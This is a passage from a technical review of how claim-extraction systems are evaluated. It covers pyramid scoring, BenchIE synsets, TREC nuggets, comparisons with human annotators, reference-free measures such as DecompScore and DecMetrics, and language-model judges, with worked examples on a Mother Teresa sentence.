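The difference between the scores shows how much of an extractor's output is related to the reference claims but divided or worded differently. DnDScore loses 28 points and Claimify fewer than three. The researchers attribute DnDScore's weak results to its copying of context into several claims. Claimify's close match probably also reflects how the reference was made. The annotators revised machine-made drafts, apparently from a version of Claimify that also ran on GPT-5.1, so the reference would have started out with Claimify's granularity and wording.

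The loose score gives less credit to claims with several matches, which makes it less lenient than it looks. If the fine set's claim about the move to India matches nothing, the set's precision is 4/5. Its recall is 2.5/3, because the reference claim about Macedonia has two matches and counts for only half a point. F is therefore 0.82, compared with 0.89 for pooled entailment. The coarse set gets 0.86 instead of 1.00, because its joined claim matches two reference claims and counts for half a point in precision. Accepting more matches can lower a score. On Chinese sentences, Claimify's loose F1 was 71.1 and its strict F1 was 71.9.

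Partial matches also affect manual evaluations. For *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), one person wrote claims for samples of tweets about US elections, and a second person validated them. The language model's claims matched 190 of the 338 human claims (56 percent). That count includes partial matches, some of which were "generalisations", where the model's claim was broader than the human one. A broader claim does not entail a more specific one, so a measure based on entailment would give a lower figure.

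The approach closest to FEVERFact's is in *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024), a paper on evidence for fact-checking. It uses a language model to split the retrieved and reference evidence into facts and check the facts in each against the other. Precision is the share of retrieved facts that the reference evidence supports, and recall is the share of reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports. *TSVer* (2025), a benchmark for checking claims against time-series data, uses the same calculation with Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare written justifications.

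*Ev2R*'s formulas use the whole of the other text as the premise, as focus and coverage do. But in the paper's description of the method, the model looks for support from "any fact" in the other text, which could mean one fact at a time. Anyone adapting the method to claim extraction should tell the model whether several claims may jointly support another.

Akhtar and colleagues warn that their comparison may underrate evidence that is correct but missing from the reference, which is how the fine set lost its point for the move to India. To compensate, they also check whether the retrieved evidence leads to the right verdict on the claim being checked. This second check can't be used for a claim extractor because its output has no verdict.

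Checking both directions takes more work than checking one, and the value of each direction depends on what the score should measure. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared ways for a language model to judge an answer against a reference answer. On ASQA, a question-answering dataset where the correct label depended on completeness, dividing the reference into claims and checking that the answer covered them was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than judging the answer as a whole. Dividing only the answer was less accurate than judging it whole. But on 60 examples labelled by hand with more tolerance for omissions, dividing the answer did slightly better than judging it as a whole. For claim sets, this suggests that coverage deserves more weight when missing a claim would do harm, and focus when the main concern is the reader's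 time.

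## Scoring against several human decompositions

The reference set for the Mother Teresa sentence leaves out her move from Ireland to India, but another annotator might have included it. With several reference sets for the same text, researchers can see which claims all annotators write and which only some do, and can account for those differences in the score. Most methods for doing this come from other tasks, mainly the evaluation of summaries and of older extraction systems.

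### The pyramid method

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the pyramid method in 2004 to evaluate automatic summaries. People who summarise the same articles choose different information, so a system's score can depend heavily on whose summary is the reference. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, describe how annotators combine several human summaries into one weighted reference:

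1. They look for information that recurs across the summaries, whatever the wording.
2. They group the words that express the same information into a summary content unit and give it a label.
3. They give each unit a weight equal to the number of summaries that express it.

Each clause of content found in only one summary becomes a unit of weight 1. The name comes from the usual shape of the result, with a few units at the top that everyone included and many at the bottom that only one person included.

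In one example, six people summarised an industrial espionage case. All six wrote that a manager named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6. Three gave the date, so that unit has a weight of 3. One of the three wrote March 16, 1993 and the other two wrote only March 1993, but the annotators treated this as one unit because all three summaries included the month. The overlaps between the summaries largely determined the size of the units, so the annotators did not need a definition of an atomic fact.

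None of the extractor evaluations described so far uses a pyramid, but the method is easy to apply to them. Suppose four annotators divide the Mother Teresa sentence into claims. A's list is the human reference set, and the other three are invented for this example. D writes only two claims, one of which joins Ireland and India, but this doesn't change the units.

| Unit | A | B | C | D | Weight |
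|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived in Macedonia | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Lived in Ireland | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Lived most of her life in India | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Stay in Macedonia lasted eighteen years | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| Moved from Ireland to India | no | yes | no | no | 1 |

The stay in Macedonia forms two units only because C, unlike the other three, left out its length.

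Nenkova and colleagues define two scores:

- original score = total weight of the output's units ÷ highest total possible with the same number of units
- modified score = total weight of the output's units ÷ highest total possible with the average number of units in the human texts

Here the annotators average four units each, and the highest total weight for four units is 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15. The last column of the next table gives a simpler measure, the output's share of the pyramid's total weight of 16.

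| Extractor output | Total weight | Original | Modified | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse set | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Fine set | 16 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Ireland and life in India only | 8 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Macedonia and the move only | 5 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The fine set no longer loses a point for the move to India, and the coarse set no longer loses any for joining two facts. The original score behaves like precision, so an output with only two facts can get 1.00 if every annotator included them. The modified score behaves like recall. Nenkova and colleagues note that it can exceed 1 in theory but never does in practice, because even human summaries include low-weight units before they have covered all the high-weight ones. A claim extractor has no word limit and can return everything, so its modified score could easily exceed 1. Measuring the share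 of all weight that the extractor captures avoids this problem.

The weights also mean something different for claims than for summaries. A summary writer with 100 or 250 words has to choose what to include, so a unit that many writers included is probably important. An annotator asked to list every claim doesn't make that choice. The move to India might have a weight of 1 because three people thought it unimportant, thought the other claims implied it, or overlooked it. Weights therefore suit a reference set of check-worthy claims better than one meant to be complete. For a complete set, researchers could ignore the weights and calculate ordinary precision and recall against the pool of all units, which Nenkova and colleagues also describe. The fine set would then score 1.00 on both, and the coarse set would score 1.00 on precision and 0.80 on recall.

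### How many annotators a pyramid needs

To find out how many human summaries a pyramid needs, Nenkova and colleagues collected ten for each of three sets of articles. They scored each summary against pyramids made from one to nine of the others. With a single reference, the same summary could score from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8.

They then checked how often using a smaller pyramid instead of the full one changed the conclusion about which of two summaries was better, treating scores within 0.06 of each other as equal. The last column shows the average correlation between the smaller and full pyramids' rankings of five summaries.

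| Summaries in the pyramid | Different conclusion | Order reversed, for pairs that differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 26% | 3% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 18% | 1% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 14% | 0% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |

Nenkova and colleagues recommend four or five summaries. This may be slightly optimistic, because the full pyramids shared many summaries with the smaller ones, which makes them more likely to agree. Simone Teufel and Hans van Halteren, who studied a similar method, concluded that 20 to 30 were necessary to keep the whole ranking almost the same, even where systems differed by a trivial amount.

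Neither number necessarily applies to claims. Annotators who divide one sentence have far less to choose from than people who summarise ten articles, so fewer annotators may be enough. Researchers could repeat the experiment with claim lists by asking ten people to divide the same few dozen sentences.

### How reliably people build and use pyramids

Two people who build a pyramid from the same summaries usually produce different numbers of units, so ordinary kappa can't be used, just as it can't for freely written claims. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) addresses this with a measure that gives partial credit when two groups overlap. *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005*, by Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues, cites an alpha of 0.81 from the 2004 study for two annotators who each built a pyramid. That is high, but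 both annotators worked from summaries that other people had written. It shows that people can recognise shared information consistently, which is easier than writing the same claims from scratch.

Agreement was lower when people decided which units a new summary expressed. At the 2005 Document Understanding Conference, a competition for summarisation systems, six pairs of annotators, untrained and short of time, reached an alpha of 0.49 to 0.68. Yet the modified scores based on their decisions had correlations of 0.78 to 0.95. Disagreements over individual units can cancel out in the total, since two units of weight 2 count as much as one of weight 4.

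*Formal and functional assessment of the pyramid method for summary content evaluation* (2009) reports a stricter test on data from the 2003 conference. Separate annotators repeated both stages, and the systems ranked in essentially the same order under both sets of annotations. Comparisons between systems can therefore be reliable even when decisions about particular units are not. Identifying which claims an extractor missed requires higher agreement than deciding which extractor is better.

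The main obstacle is the manual work required. *PyrEval* (Gao, Warner and Passonneau) automates the method by representing phrases as vectors and grouping similar ones into units. A version for claims would have the weaknesses of similarity matching, including a tendency to group a claim with its contradiction.

### One reference, many texts

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, kept the small units and dropped the weights. Their benchmark, RoSE, evaluates summaries of news articles and chat dialogues. The researchers divided one reference summary per text into atomic content units. For each sentence, they wrote one unit for the main statement and one for each further fact, adding only as much of the main statement as the fact needed. Crowd workers then decided whether each system's summary contained each unit. With A for the set of units and Aₛ for those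 found in summary s, the score is a form of recall:

f(s, A) = |Aₛ| ÷ |A|

Long summaries tend to contain more units, so a second version multiplies f by a penalty when the summary has more words than the reference:

penalty = exp(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|) ÷ α))

Here |s| and |r| are the lengths of the summary and the reference, and α is a constant that controls the strength of the penalty (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha). If α were 2, a summary twice as long as the reference would keep 61 percent of its score.

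The crowd workers agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75, but that figure covers only the matching stage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people would write different units, but argue that this should not bias a comparison because every system is scored against the same ones. This is only partly convincing. If the writer splits one fact into three units and leaves another whole, a system that includes the first fact gains three times as much as a system that includes the second. These differences should roughly balance out over hundreds of texts, unless the writers have a consistent habit that favours one system.

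RoSE also shows how collecting more references for each text, and therefore covering fewer texts, lowers the chance of detecting a difference between systems. When two systems differed by one to two points on a measure of word overlap, a test with 100 texts had about a 20 percent chance of detecting the difference, and a test with 500 had about a 50 percent chance. A team that can collect 500 claim lists could get five for each of 100 texts or one for each of 500. Collecting five per text shows how much annotators differ, but one per text is probably better for separating two similar extractors, as long as several annotators divide the texts so that no one person's habits dominate.

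### Listing every acceptable form

Open information extraction, an older task related to claim extraction, turns sentences into triples of a subject, a relation and an object. CaRB, a benchmark for this task, normally has one reference triple per fact and gives credit for shared words. *BenchIE* (Gashteovski, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows that this scoring can miss errors, using a sentence which says that Senator Mitchell is confident he has sufficient votes to block a measure with procedural actions. An extractor that returns "sufficient votes" as the object gets a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50. One that returns "sufficient actions" gets the same scores, although its triple is false.

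BenchIE replaces the single reference with fact synsets. Each synset is meant to contain every acceptable triple for one fact, and an extracted triple counts as correct only if it exactly matches one of them. Several triples from the same synset count as one correct fact, so restating a fact does not raise an extractor's score.

| Extractor | CaRB | BenchIE |
|---|---|---|
| M²OIE | 0.61 | 0.23 |
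| ClausIE | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| OpenIE6 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| ROIE | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| MinIE | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Naive baseline | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Stanford OIE | 0.22 | 0.13 |

M²OIE falls from first place to fourth, and MinIE rises from fifth to joint first. The naive baseline, which cuts each sentence at a verb, has the highest recall on CaRB, 0.70, but a recall of 0.02 on BenchIE.

BenchIE is clearly right about the baseline. The other changes in order are harder to interpret, because BenchIE introduced many references and exact matching together, and either could have caused them. Its first author, Kiril Gashteovski, was also first author of the paper that introduced MinIE, so the benchmark may share some of MinIE's assumptions about what makes a good triple.

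Listing every acceptable form of a fact is laborious because each optional word doubles the number of forms. Six optional words give 64 versions of one triple. For 300 English sentences, BenchIE has 136,357 triples in 1,350 synsets, an average of 101 per fact, whereas CaRB has 783 triples for the same sentences. Two experts spent 80 hours each on BenchIE's list, or about 32 minutes of combined work per sentence. At that rate, FEVERFact's 4,400 sentences would take more than 2,300 hours.

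In *BenchIEFL*, Lamarche and Langlais (2024) examined 50 of BenchIE's sentences and found that the reference annotations for 26 of them lacked at least one fact. Exact matching had also rejected at least one extraction they considered valid in 26 sentences. Some of the missing facts reflect a difference in scope, since BenchIE covers only facts expressed by a verb, while Lamarche and Langlais also wanted simple inferences. But 28 sentences had the same fact in two synsets, and 15 had a synset that mixed different facts.

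Lamarche and Langlais re-annotated all 300 sentences with more facts, fewer versions of each and a more flexible matching rule. They report that the new scores correlate much more strongly with how useful the extractors are in three other tasks.

Exact matching would not work for claims. The triples mostly reuse words from the sentence, but claim extractors write freely, and nobody could list every paraphrase of "Mother Teresa lived in Ireland". The grouping is still worth borrowing. Annotators could group a few versions of each fact and leave paraphrases to an entailment model, but they would have to decide how much detail a version can omit. BenchIE puts "sufficient votes" and "sufficient votes to block such a measure" in the same synset. If annotators treated "lived in Macedonia" and "lived in Macedonia for eighteen years" the same way, an extractor could drop the duration without losing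 a point.

### Required and optional facts

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search and question-answering systems, has allowed for variation in a simpler way. For questions that need a long answer, its assessors listed "information nuggets", or atomic pieces of relevant information, and marked each as vital or non-vital. Nenkova and colleagues explain that a good answer must contain the vital nuggets and may contain the others.

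The distinction between vital and optional facts is also borrowed, although Niwa and colleagues make a similar one when they label claims in chatbot answers as "main" or "sub". Suppose an annotator marks the three places where Mother Teresa lived as vital, and the length of her stay in Macedonia and the move to India as optional. If recall counts only vital facts and precision accepts both kinds, the coarse and fine sets both have perfect recall and precision. An extractor that returns only the facts about Ireland and India has a recall of 2/3.

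The assessors found nuggets mainly by reading the systems' answers, along with the searches made by the person who wrote the question. This makes the list more complete, because it can include valid facts the assessors had not thought of. BenchIE's annotators similarly reviewed the extractors' output for correct triples they had missed. A system evaluated after the list is finished does not get this benefit, so researchers need to review its unmatched claims before comparing it with the others.

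Because nuggets come mostly from systems, the number of answers that contain a nugget is not evidence that people consider it important. Assessors have to judge importance directly, and Nenkova and colleagues point out that they can disagree. With several human claim lists, researchers could count annotators instead, for example by treating a claim as vital if at least three of four wrote it. In 2005, Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman suggested combining nuggets and pyramids.

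### Comparing an extractor with the human range

A low score can mean that an extractor is poor or that the task allows many good answers, and scoring people in the same way helps to distinguish the two. At the 2005 conference, nine people summarised each set of articles. Seven of the summaries went into the pyramid, and annotators scored the other two alongside the systems. Passonneau and colleagues report average original scores of 0.54 and 0.49 for the two groups of human summaries, and between 0.12 and 0.25 for the systems. The best system scored about half as high as people did, although someone who saw only its score might think it had captured just a quarter of what it should have.

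For claims, researchers can treat each annotator as an extractor and score that person's list against the others' lists. The table shows the average pairwise F1 for the four annotators above, calculated by counting shared units.

| List | Compared with | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | B, C and D | 0.92 |
| Annotator B | A, C and D | 0.84 |
| Annotator C | A, B and D | 0.82 |
| Annotator D | A, B and C | 0.92 |
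| Coarse set | All four | 0.94 |
| Ireland and life in India only | All four | 0.68 |

The shortest output scores well below the human range. The coarse set scores above it but is no better than the lists by A and D, which contain the same units. It scores higher because it is compared with both of those lists, whereas A and D are each compared with only one list identical to their own. An extractor that returns what most people would write can agree with them more than they agree with each other. The human range is therefore a poor upper limit for scores, though it still helps in interpreting them.

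Comparing an extractor's score with a person's is fair only if both are scored against the same number of references. Some measures keep the best score from any reference, which rises as references are added, so an extractor compared with four lists would have an advantage over a person compared with three. To avoid this, researchers can leave out one annotator at a time and score both the extractor and that annotator against the other annotators' lists.

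Studies of claim extraction have already used this method, though only informally, but have not used pyramids or synsets. In Schmidt and colleagues' study, agreement between people varied too much to give a clear benchmark. In Makaiová and colleagues' study, the spelling-based measure put the human range too low. The range can also be too high, for example when annotators edit the same draft.

### Whether to keep disagreement or remove it

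Pyramids, optional facts and human ranges all assume that some disagreement is legitimate. Schmidt and colleagues instead attribute disagreement to unfinished guidelines, and ask how anyone can evaluate factual correctness when the reference "disagrees with itself". Their proposed tool would show annotators where their lists differ, so that the team can revise the guidelines and annotate again until agreement is high enough. *QAPyramid* (2024), a later development of the pyramid method, likewise treats low agreement as a key sign of unreliable human evaluation, because others will struggle to reproduce the results.

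Vague instructions cause some of the disagreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found missing definitions and unclear scales, which led annotators to interpret the same task differently. Averaging their answers isn't useful in that case, because they were answering different questions.

But guidelines can also produce agreement by ruling out reasonable answers. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish reliability, which suffers from random error, from validity, which suffers from systematic error. A rule limiting annotators to two claims per sentence would make their lists more alike but make the reference worse for anyone who needs every claim. Nenkova and colleagues observe that summaries with different content can be equally good. If this is also true of claim lists, an extractor should not lose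 points for choosing one acceptable list over another.

The better policy depends on what the annotators disagree about. If they differ only in how finely they divide the same content, a convention or a matching rule that ignores granularity can remove the disagreement with little downside. If they differ over which claims matter, weighting the claims preserves information that a single list would lose, particularly when the extractor's users have different interests. Claims that an annotator overlooked should go into the reference. Annotators can often identify these by reviewing each other's lists and saying which extra claims they would accept.

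Weights work badly when the source is ambiguous. Suppose two annotators think that Ryo Taniguchi announced the winning project and two think that he created it. Each claim has a weight of 2, so an extractor gets the most credit by returning both, although neither reading supports both claims. A better method is to score the extractor against each annotator's complete list and keep the best result. But an extractor can then score well by matching one careless annotator's list, so someone has to check the lists first.

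Asking the same annotators to repeat the task after a few weeks would help show how much disagreement is worth keeping. Nenkova and colleagues cite research from 1961 in which people selecting sentences for a summary made different choices on different occasions. If annotators differ from their own earlier lists as much as from other people's, the variation is mostly noise and weights would preserve little of value. If they repeat their own choices but still differ from each other, they probably disagree about what a good list contains, and merging their lists would hide this.

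## Judging an extractor without reference claims

Every method so far needs people to write or approve claims for each test text, which makes it slow to test an extractor on new material. Reference-free methods instead compare the claims with the source text, usually with a language model as the judge, and can cover thousands of sentences cheaply. But judging whether a list is complete requires some idea of what a complete list would contain, so the questions about granularity and selection still apply.

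### Support by the source text

The easiest check is whether the source entails each claim. Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-4o judge this for four extractors, and it rated 99.2 percent of VeriScore's claims as entailed, 99.0 percent of Claimify's, 96.6 percent of SAFE's and 89.1 percent of DnD's. The check catches invented and distorted claims, so DnD's result is a real weakness, but it does not catch omissions. VeriScore scored highest even though it skipped about a third of the sentences that annotators considered factual, and a program that copied every sentence unchanged would score 100 percent.

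Ullrich and colleagues automate three further checks on individual claims, along with their own test of support:

- Atomicity: a model looks for relations between entities, and the claim passes if it finds no more than one.
- Fluency: a model corrects the claim's grammar, and the claim passes if the correction is no improvement.
- Decontextualisation: a model adds missing context, and the claim passes if it comes back unchanged.
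- Faithfulness: AlignScore, the model they also use for focus and coverage, rates how well the source supports the claim.

They used F1 to compare the results with human grades, and took scores of 0.80 or more as evidence that the checks are sound. But people graded nearly all the claims as good, so a program that approved every claim would also get a high F1. The last column gives an estimate of that score, assuming that the most common grade was "good" and that F1 treats "good" as the positive label.

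| Criterion | Share with the most common grade | F1 of the automatic check | F1 of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | 98% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Fluency | 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Decontextualisation | 91% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Faithfulness | 84% | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Only the faithfulness check does better than approving every claim, and only by 0.01. The fluency check passed 70 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's claims, whereas people judged 97 percent fluent in a smaller sample. Automatic checks like these can show that an extractor has no gross faults, but on this evidence they are poor at picking out the few bad claims.

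### Counting supported claims

Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per passage that the source supports. Because it is a count and not a percentage, an extractor scores lower when it leaves out claims. It also scores higher when it splits claims more finely, whether or not anyone needs the finer claims.

DecompScore can give a higher score to a method whose claims are less often supported by the source. The source supported about 99 percent of the claims from the WiCE prompt, and Wanner and colleagues judged their coverage to be high. It supported only 86 percent of the claims from PredPatt, a parser that breaks sentences into predicates and their arguments, which a language model then turns into full sentences. One of these claims, from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Yet PredPatt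 has a DecompScore of 29.2, while the WiCE prompt has 20.0, the lowest of the six methods tested.

Wanner and colleagues wanted to locate errors in chatbot-written biographies, and small claims help with that. They don't treat the number of claims as sufficient, so they also examine the claims themselves for evidence of coverage and atomicity. They acknowledge that the best DecompScore for a passage is hard to determine without reference decompositions. A score of 42 is better than one of 32 only if the passage contains at least 42 claims worth separating.

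### DecMetrics

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a model can raise this count by paraphrasing the same claims, and that the count does not measure completeness. Huang proposes three measures. Let c be the source text and a₁ to aₙ the extracted claims:

- completeness = the probability, according to an entailment model, that a₁ to aₙ joined together support c
- correctness = the share of the claims a₁ to aₙ that c supports
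- semantic entropy = −Σ P(k) log P(k), summed over clusters k, where P(k) is the share of the claims that fall in cluster k

Two claims belong to the same cluster if either entails the other. The table gives DecompScore's count and semantic entropy for the Mother Teresa sentence. The entropies use natural logarithms and assume that, apart from the rewordings, only the fine set's two claims about Macedonia share a cluster.

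| Output | Supported claims | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence, unchanged | 1 | 0 |
| Coarse set | 2 | 0.69 |
| Human reference set | 3 | 1.10 |
| Fine set | 5 | 1.33 |
| Fine set with three rewordings of the Ireland claim | 8 | 1.21 |

Entropy falls when an extractor repeats itself, which answers Huang's objection. Finer splitting still scores higher, because n unrelated claims have an entropy of log n. The right value also depends on the text. For example, a correct decomposition of a sentence that states one fact has an entropy of 0.

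The clustering rule can also merge too many claims. Suppose the fine set included "Mother Teresa lived somewhere". All five of its other claims entail this one, so the rule, read literally, puts every claim in one cluster, and entropy drops from 1.33 to 0.

Completeness has a different problem. It measures only whether the claims support the whole text, not how much of it they support. Huang trained the entailment model to reject any list from which a claim had been removed. The human reference set would presumably fail because it omits the move from Ireland to India. Even the fine set doesn't say that Mother Teresa went to Ireland after Macedonia, so a strict judge would reject it too.

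Huang says that a good extractor needs high scores on all three measures. This rules out a small Llama model that had by far the highest entropy, 2.62, but a completeness of 24 percent and a correctness of 11 percent. To train an extractor, however, Huang used the sum of the three measures as a reward, with equal weights by default. By that sum the Llama model would come first with 2.97, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-32B (2.23) and Huang's own best extractor (2.21), because entropy has no upper limit and the other two measures cannot exceed 1.

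The entailment model was trained on Qwen3-32B's decompositions of Wikipedia summaries. On test examples produced by the same process, its accuracy was 99 percent, compared with 94 percent for the best existing model. On two standard entailment datasets it reached only 83 and 72 percent, while the best existing models reached 95 and 94. It may therefore have learned how Qwen divides text as much as it learned entailment. In that case, an extractor's high score would partly reflect how closely its way of dividing text matches Qwen's.

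### Listing the elements of a sentence

Metropolitansky and Larson measure completeness more finely, with what they call element-level coverage. One prompt has GPT-4o break a sentence into elements, or distinct pieces of information, and label each one verifiable or unverifiable. With another prompt, the model compares each element with all the claims extracted from the sentence and decides whether they cover it explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Every extractor faces the same list of elements for a given sentence. The results count as follows:

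| Element | Covered explicitly | Covered implicitly | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | True positive | True positive | False negative |
| Unverifiable | False positive | True negative | True negative |

An extractor loses nothing for covering an unverifiable element implicitly, because it may not have included the element deliberately.

The sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" naturally divides into three elements. That the flag is iconic is unverifiable, while the numbers of stars and stripes are verifiable. An extractor that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" gets one false positive and two false negatives, so its F1 is 0. An extractor that returns a claim for each number gets an F1 of 1. The sentence-level scoring described earlier would give both extractors full credit for finding something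 factual.

Precision here is the share of covered elements that are verifiable, and recall is the share of verifiable elements that the claims cover. The table lists these scores with two measures of support. Each count of entailed claims is the extractor's number of claims multiplied by the share entailed, and these counts rank the extractors as DecompScore would. The last row, also calculated, is for a hypothetical extractor that copies every sentence unchanged.

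| | Claims entailed | Number entailed | Element precision (%) | Element recall (%) | Element F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 12,300 | 96.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| DnD | 89.1% | 24,700 | 81.2 | 92.2 | 86.3 |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 22,000 | 81.7 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 7,400 | 98.6 | 56.1 | 71.5 |
| Every sentence unchanged | 100% | – | 79 | 100 | 88 |

VeriScore has the highest share of entailed claims, DnD the largest number of them, and Claimify the highest element-level F1. All three results come from the same claims, so a developer has to decide what the extractor is for before choosing a measure.

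Claimify and SAFE have almost the same recall, and DnD has higher recall than either. Claimify leads on F1 because it leaves out unverifiable content, so its lead depends on the labels GPT-4o gave the elements. Someone who wanted every statement in an answer, including opinions, would prefer DnD by this measure.

The last row follows from the published scores, which imply that about 79 percent of the elements were verifiable. An extractor that copied everything would cover all the verifiable elements and the unverifiable 21 percent, and its F1 of 88 would beat three of the four real extractors. Element-level coverage does not measure whether an extractor has divided sentences into separate claims. It also doesn't count invented claims, because a claim with no basis in the sentence matches no element. DnD's unsupported claims, for example, need not lower its element-level precision. Metropolitansky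 and Larson make up for this by reporting entailment separately.

### A reference set written by a model

The list of elements that GPT-4o writes for each sentence is a decomposition of that sentence, so element-level coverage does use a reference set. Using the same list for every extractor improves on DecompScore, because an extractor can't raise its score simply by splitting more finely. But GPT-4o still has to make the choices that people make when they write reference claims.

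The F1 scores for the Mother Teresa sentence depend on which elements the model lists, and none of the three lists below is wrong. If the model lists five elements that match the five claims in the fine set, the fine set gets an F1 of 1.00. The coarse set and the human reference set both miss the move to India and get 0.89. If the model also lists the fact that Ireland came after Macedonia, the fine set falls to 0.91 and the other two to 0.80. If it leaves out both that fact and the move to India, all three sets get 1.00.

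When two people write different lists, researchers can measure the disagreement. A single run of one model produces only one list, which hides the disagreement without resolving it. Researchers could recover some of it by having several different models list the elements and checking whether the extractors rank in the same order with each list.

Errors that the extractor and the judge share are harder to detect. Metropolitansky and Larson ran all the extractors on GPT-4o and used the same model to list the elements and judge coverage. If GPT-4o tends to miss implied facts, it may omit them from both the claims and the list of elements, and the omission would not lower the extractor's score. Such errors do occur, as in the dopamine example, where the judge did not detect a lost link between two claims.

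The element labels can be compared with human judgement at the sentence level. When a sentence was counted as factual if it had at least one verifiable element, the result matched the annotators' label for 81 percent of sentences. Claimify's decisions matched for 91.8 percent, so the judge was less accurate on this question than the extractor. Metropolitansky and Larson scored only the sentences where the labels agreed. This keeps the element-level results consistent with the sentence-level ones, but it excludes many sentences whose verifiability is hard to decide. Including them would probably lower the F1 scores.

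The two researchers also reviewed a random sample of 80 sentences by hand. The element lists met all their quality criteria for 95 percent of the sentences, and they agreed with 97 percent of the coverage labels. With only 80 sentences, the true rate for the lists could plausibly be as low as 88 percent. The review is decent evidence that the lists are acceptable but weaker evidence that they are complete, because the reviewers were assessing finished lists, and people seem to agree less about what is missing from a list than about what is in it. A stricter test would have people write elements for some sentences before seeing the model's, creating a small human reference set to test the judge instead of the extractor.

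### How far people agree when they grade claims

Human grades are the usual check on automatic measures, so their consistency matters. Grading existing claims should be easier than writing them, because everyone works from the same list. Ullrich and colleagues had two to five people grade each claim in a sample. Their percentage agreement counts a claim as agreed only if all its annotators gave it the same grade, which is less likely with five people than with two.

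| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 | All annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | 0.27 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Fluency | 0.41 | 0.86 | 86% |
| Decontextualisation | −0.01 | 0.85 | 97% |
| Faithfulness | 0.53 | 0.83 | 84% |

Alpha and AC1 differ because one label dominates. Faithfulness had the most varied grades and the highest alpha, so the evidence that annotators recognised the same bad claims is strongest for that criterion.

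The two figures for decontextualisation, 97 percent agreement and an AC1 of 0.85, are inconsistent. If all annotators agreed on 97 percent of claims, AC1 would be at least 0.94, however the grades were distributed. The 87 percent agreement given for atomicity would fit an AC1 of 0.85 well. The two percentages may therefore have been swapped, so neither is strong evidence.

Agreement was better in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, with the Fleiss' kappa of 0.5 to 0.88 mentioned earlier. The three annotators, all authors of the paper, graded claims that four extractors had drawn from 25 chatbot answers. They gave yes-or-no judgements on five criteria:

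- verifiability, coherence and clarity, for each claim
- completeness and uniqueness, for the whole list of claims from a sentence

All three agreed in 74 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the criterion. Their shared expertise probably helped, and perhaps the choice of extractors did too, because the outputs differed a great deal. FActScore's claims were about as complete as the best of the others but scored near zero for uniqueness, since they overlapped heavily and included trivial statements, such as that a date is a date. When some outputs clearly fail a criterion, both labels are common, and kappa can measure agreement beyond chance. FEVERFact's annotators, by contrast, saw few failures of any kind.

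The uniqueness grades also reveal overlapping and trivial claims, which a count of supported claims hides. These claims all follow from the source, so each one adds to a DecompScore.

### Language models as judges

Grading by hand is still slow, so several teams have a language model apply the criteria. *What and Whose Knowledge?* compared a model judge with the two annotators described earlier, after a third person had settled their ties. On 100 items for each task, the judge's ratings of claim quality correlated with the human ratings at 0.60, and its counts of missing claims correlated with the human counts at 0.68.

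The two annotators' correlations with each other were 0.74 for quality and 0.58 for omissions, so the judge agreed with people less well than they agreed with each other about quality, but apparently better about omissions. The omissions comparison favors the judge, because the settled human counts it was compared with should contain less random error than one person's counts. The team also developed the judge's prompts to match human labels. If it used these same 100 items to do so, the judge's correlations would be somewhat lower on new ones.

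A correlation of 0.60 is too low to trust the rating of any one claim. Averages over thousands of claims are more reliable, provided the judge isn't biased towards one extractor's style. The team used the judge to choose between three extraction prompts on a sample of 6,000 items:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim quality (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.67 | 4.69 |
| Missing claims per passage | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

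The prompt that produced the best claims also missed the most claims, about four times as many as the first prompt. The team chose it because accuracy mattered more than completeness for their study. Given the same figures, a fact-checker worried about omissions could reasonably have chosen the first prompt.

Model judges can also be used to train extractors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition*, a Llama model checks each claim against a list of criteria, and the result forms part of the reward. An extractor trained this way will tend to produce claims that its judge scores highly, so scores from the same judge would be poor evidence that it had improved, and the blind human grading was a better test.

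### Testing missing context through the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson test for missing context by expanding a claim and checking whether the verdict changes. A fact-checking system searches for evidence separately for the original and expanded versions and labels each as supported or not. The test also detects cases where both versions are supported but the evidence for the original does not support the expanded claim. For example, a page about a building designer called John Miller might support "Miller has been described as an architect", although the source was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy.

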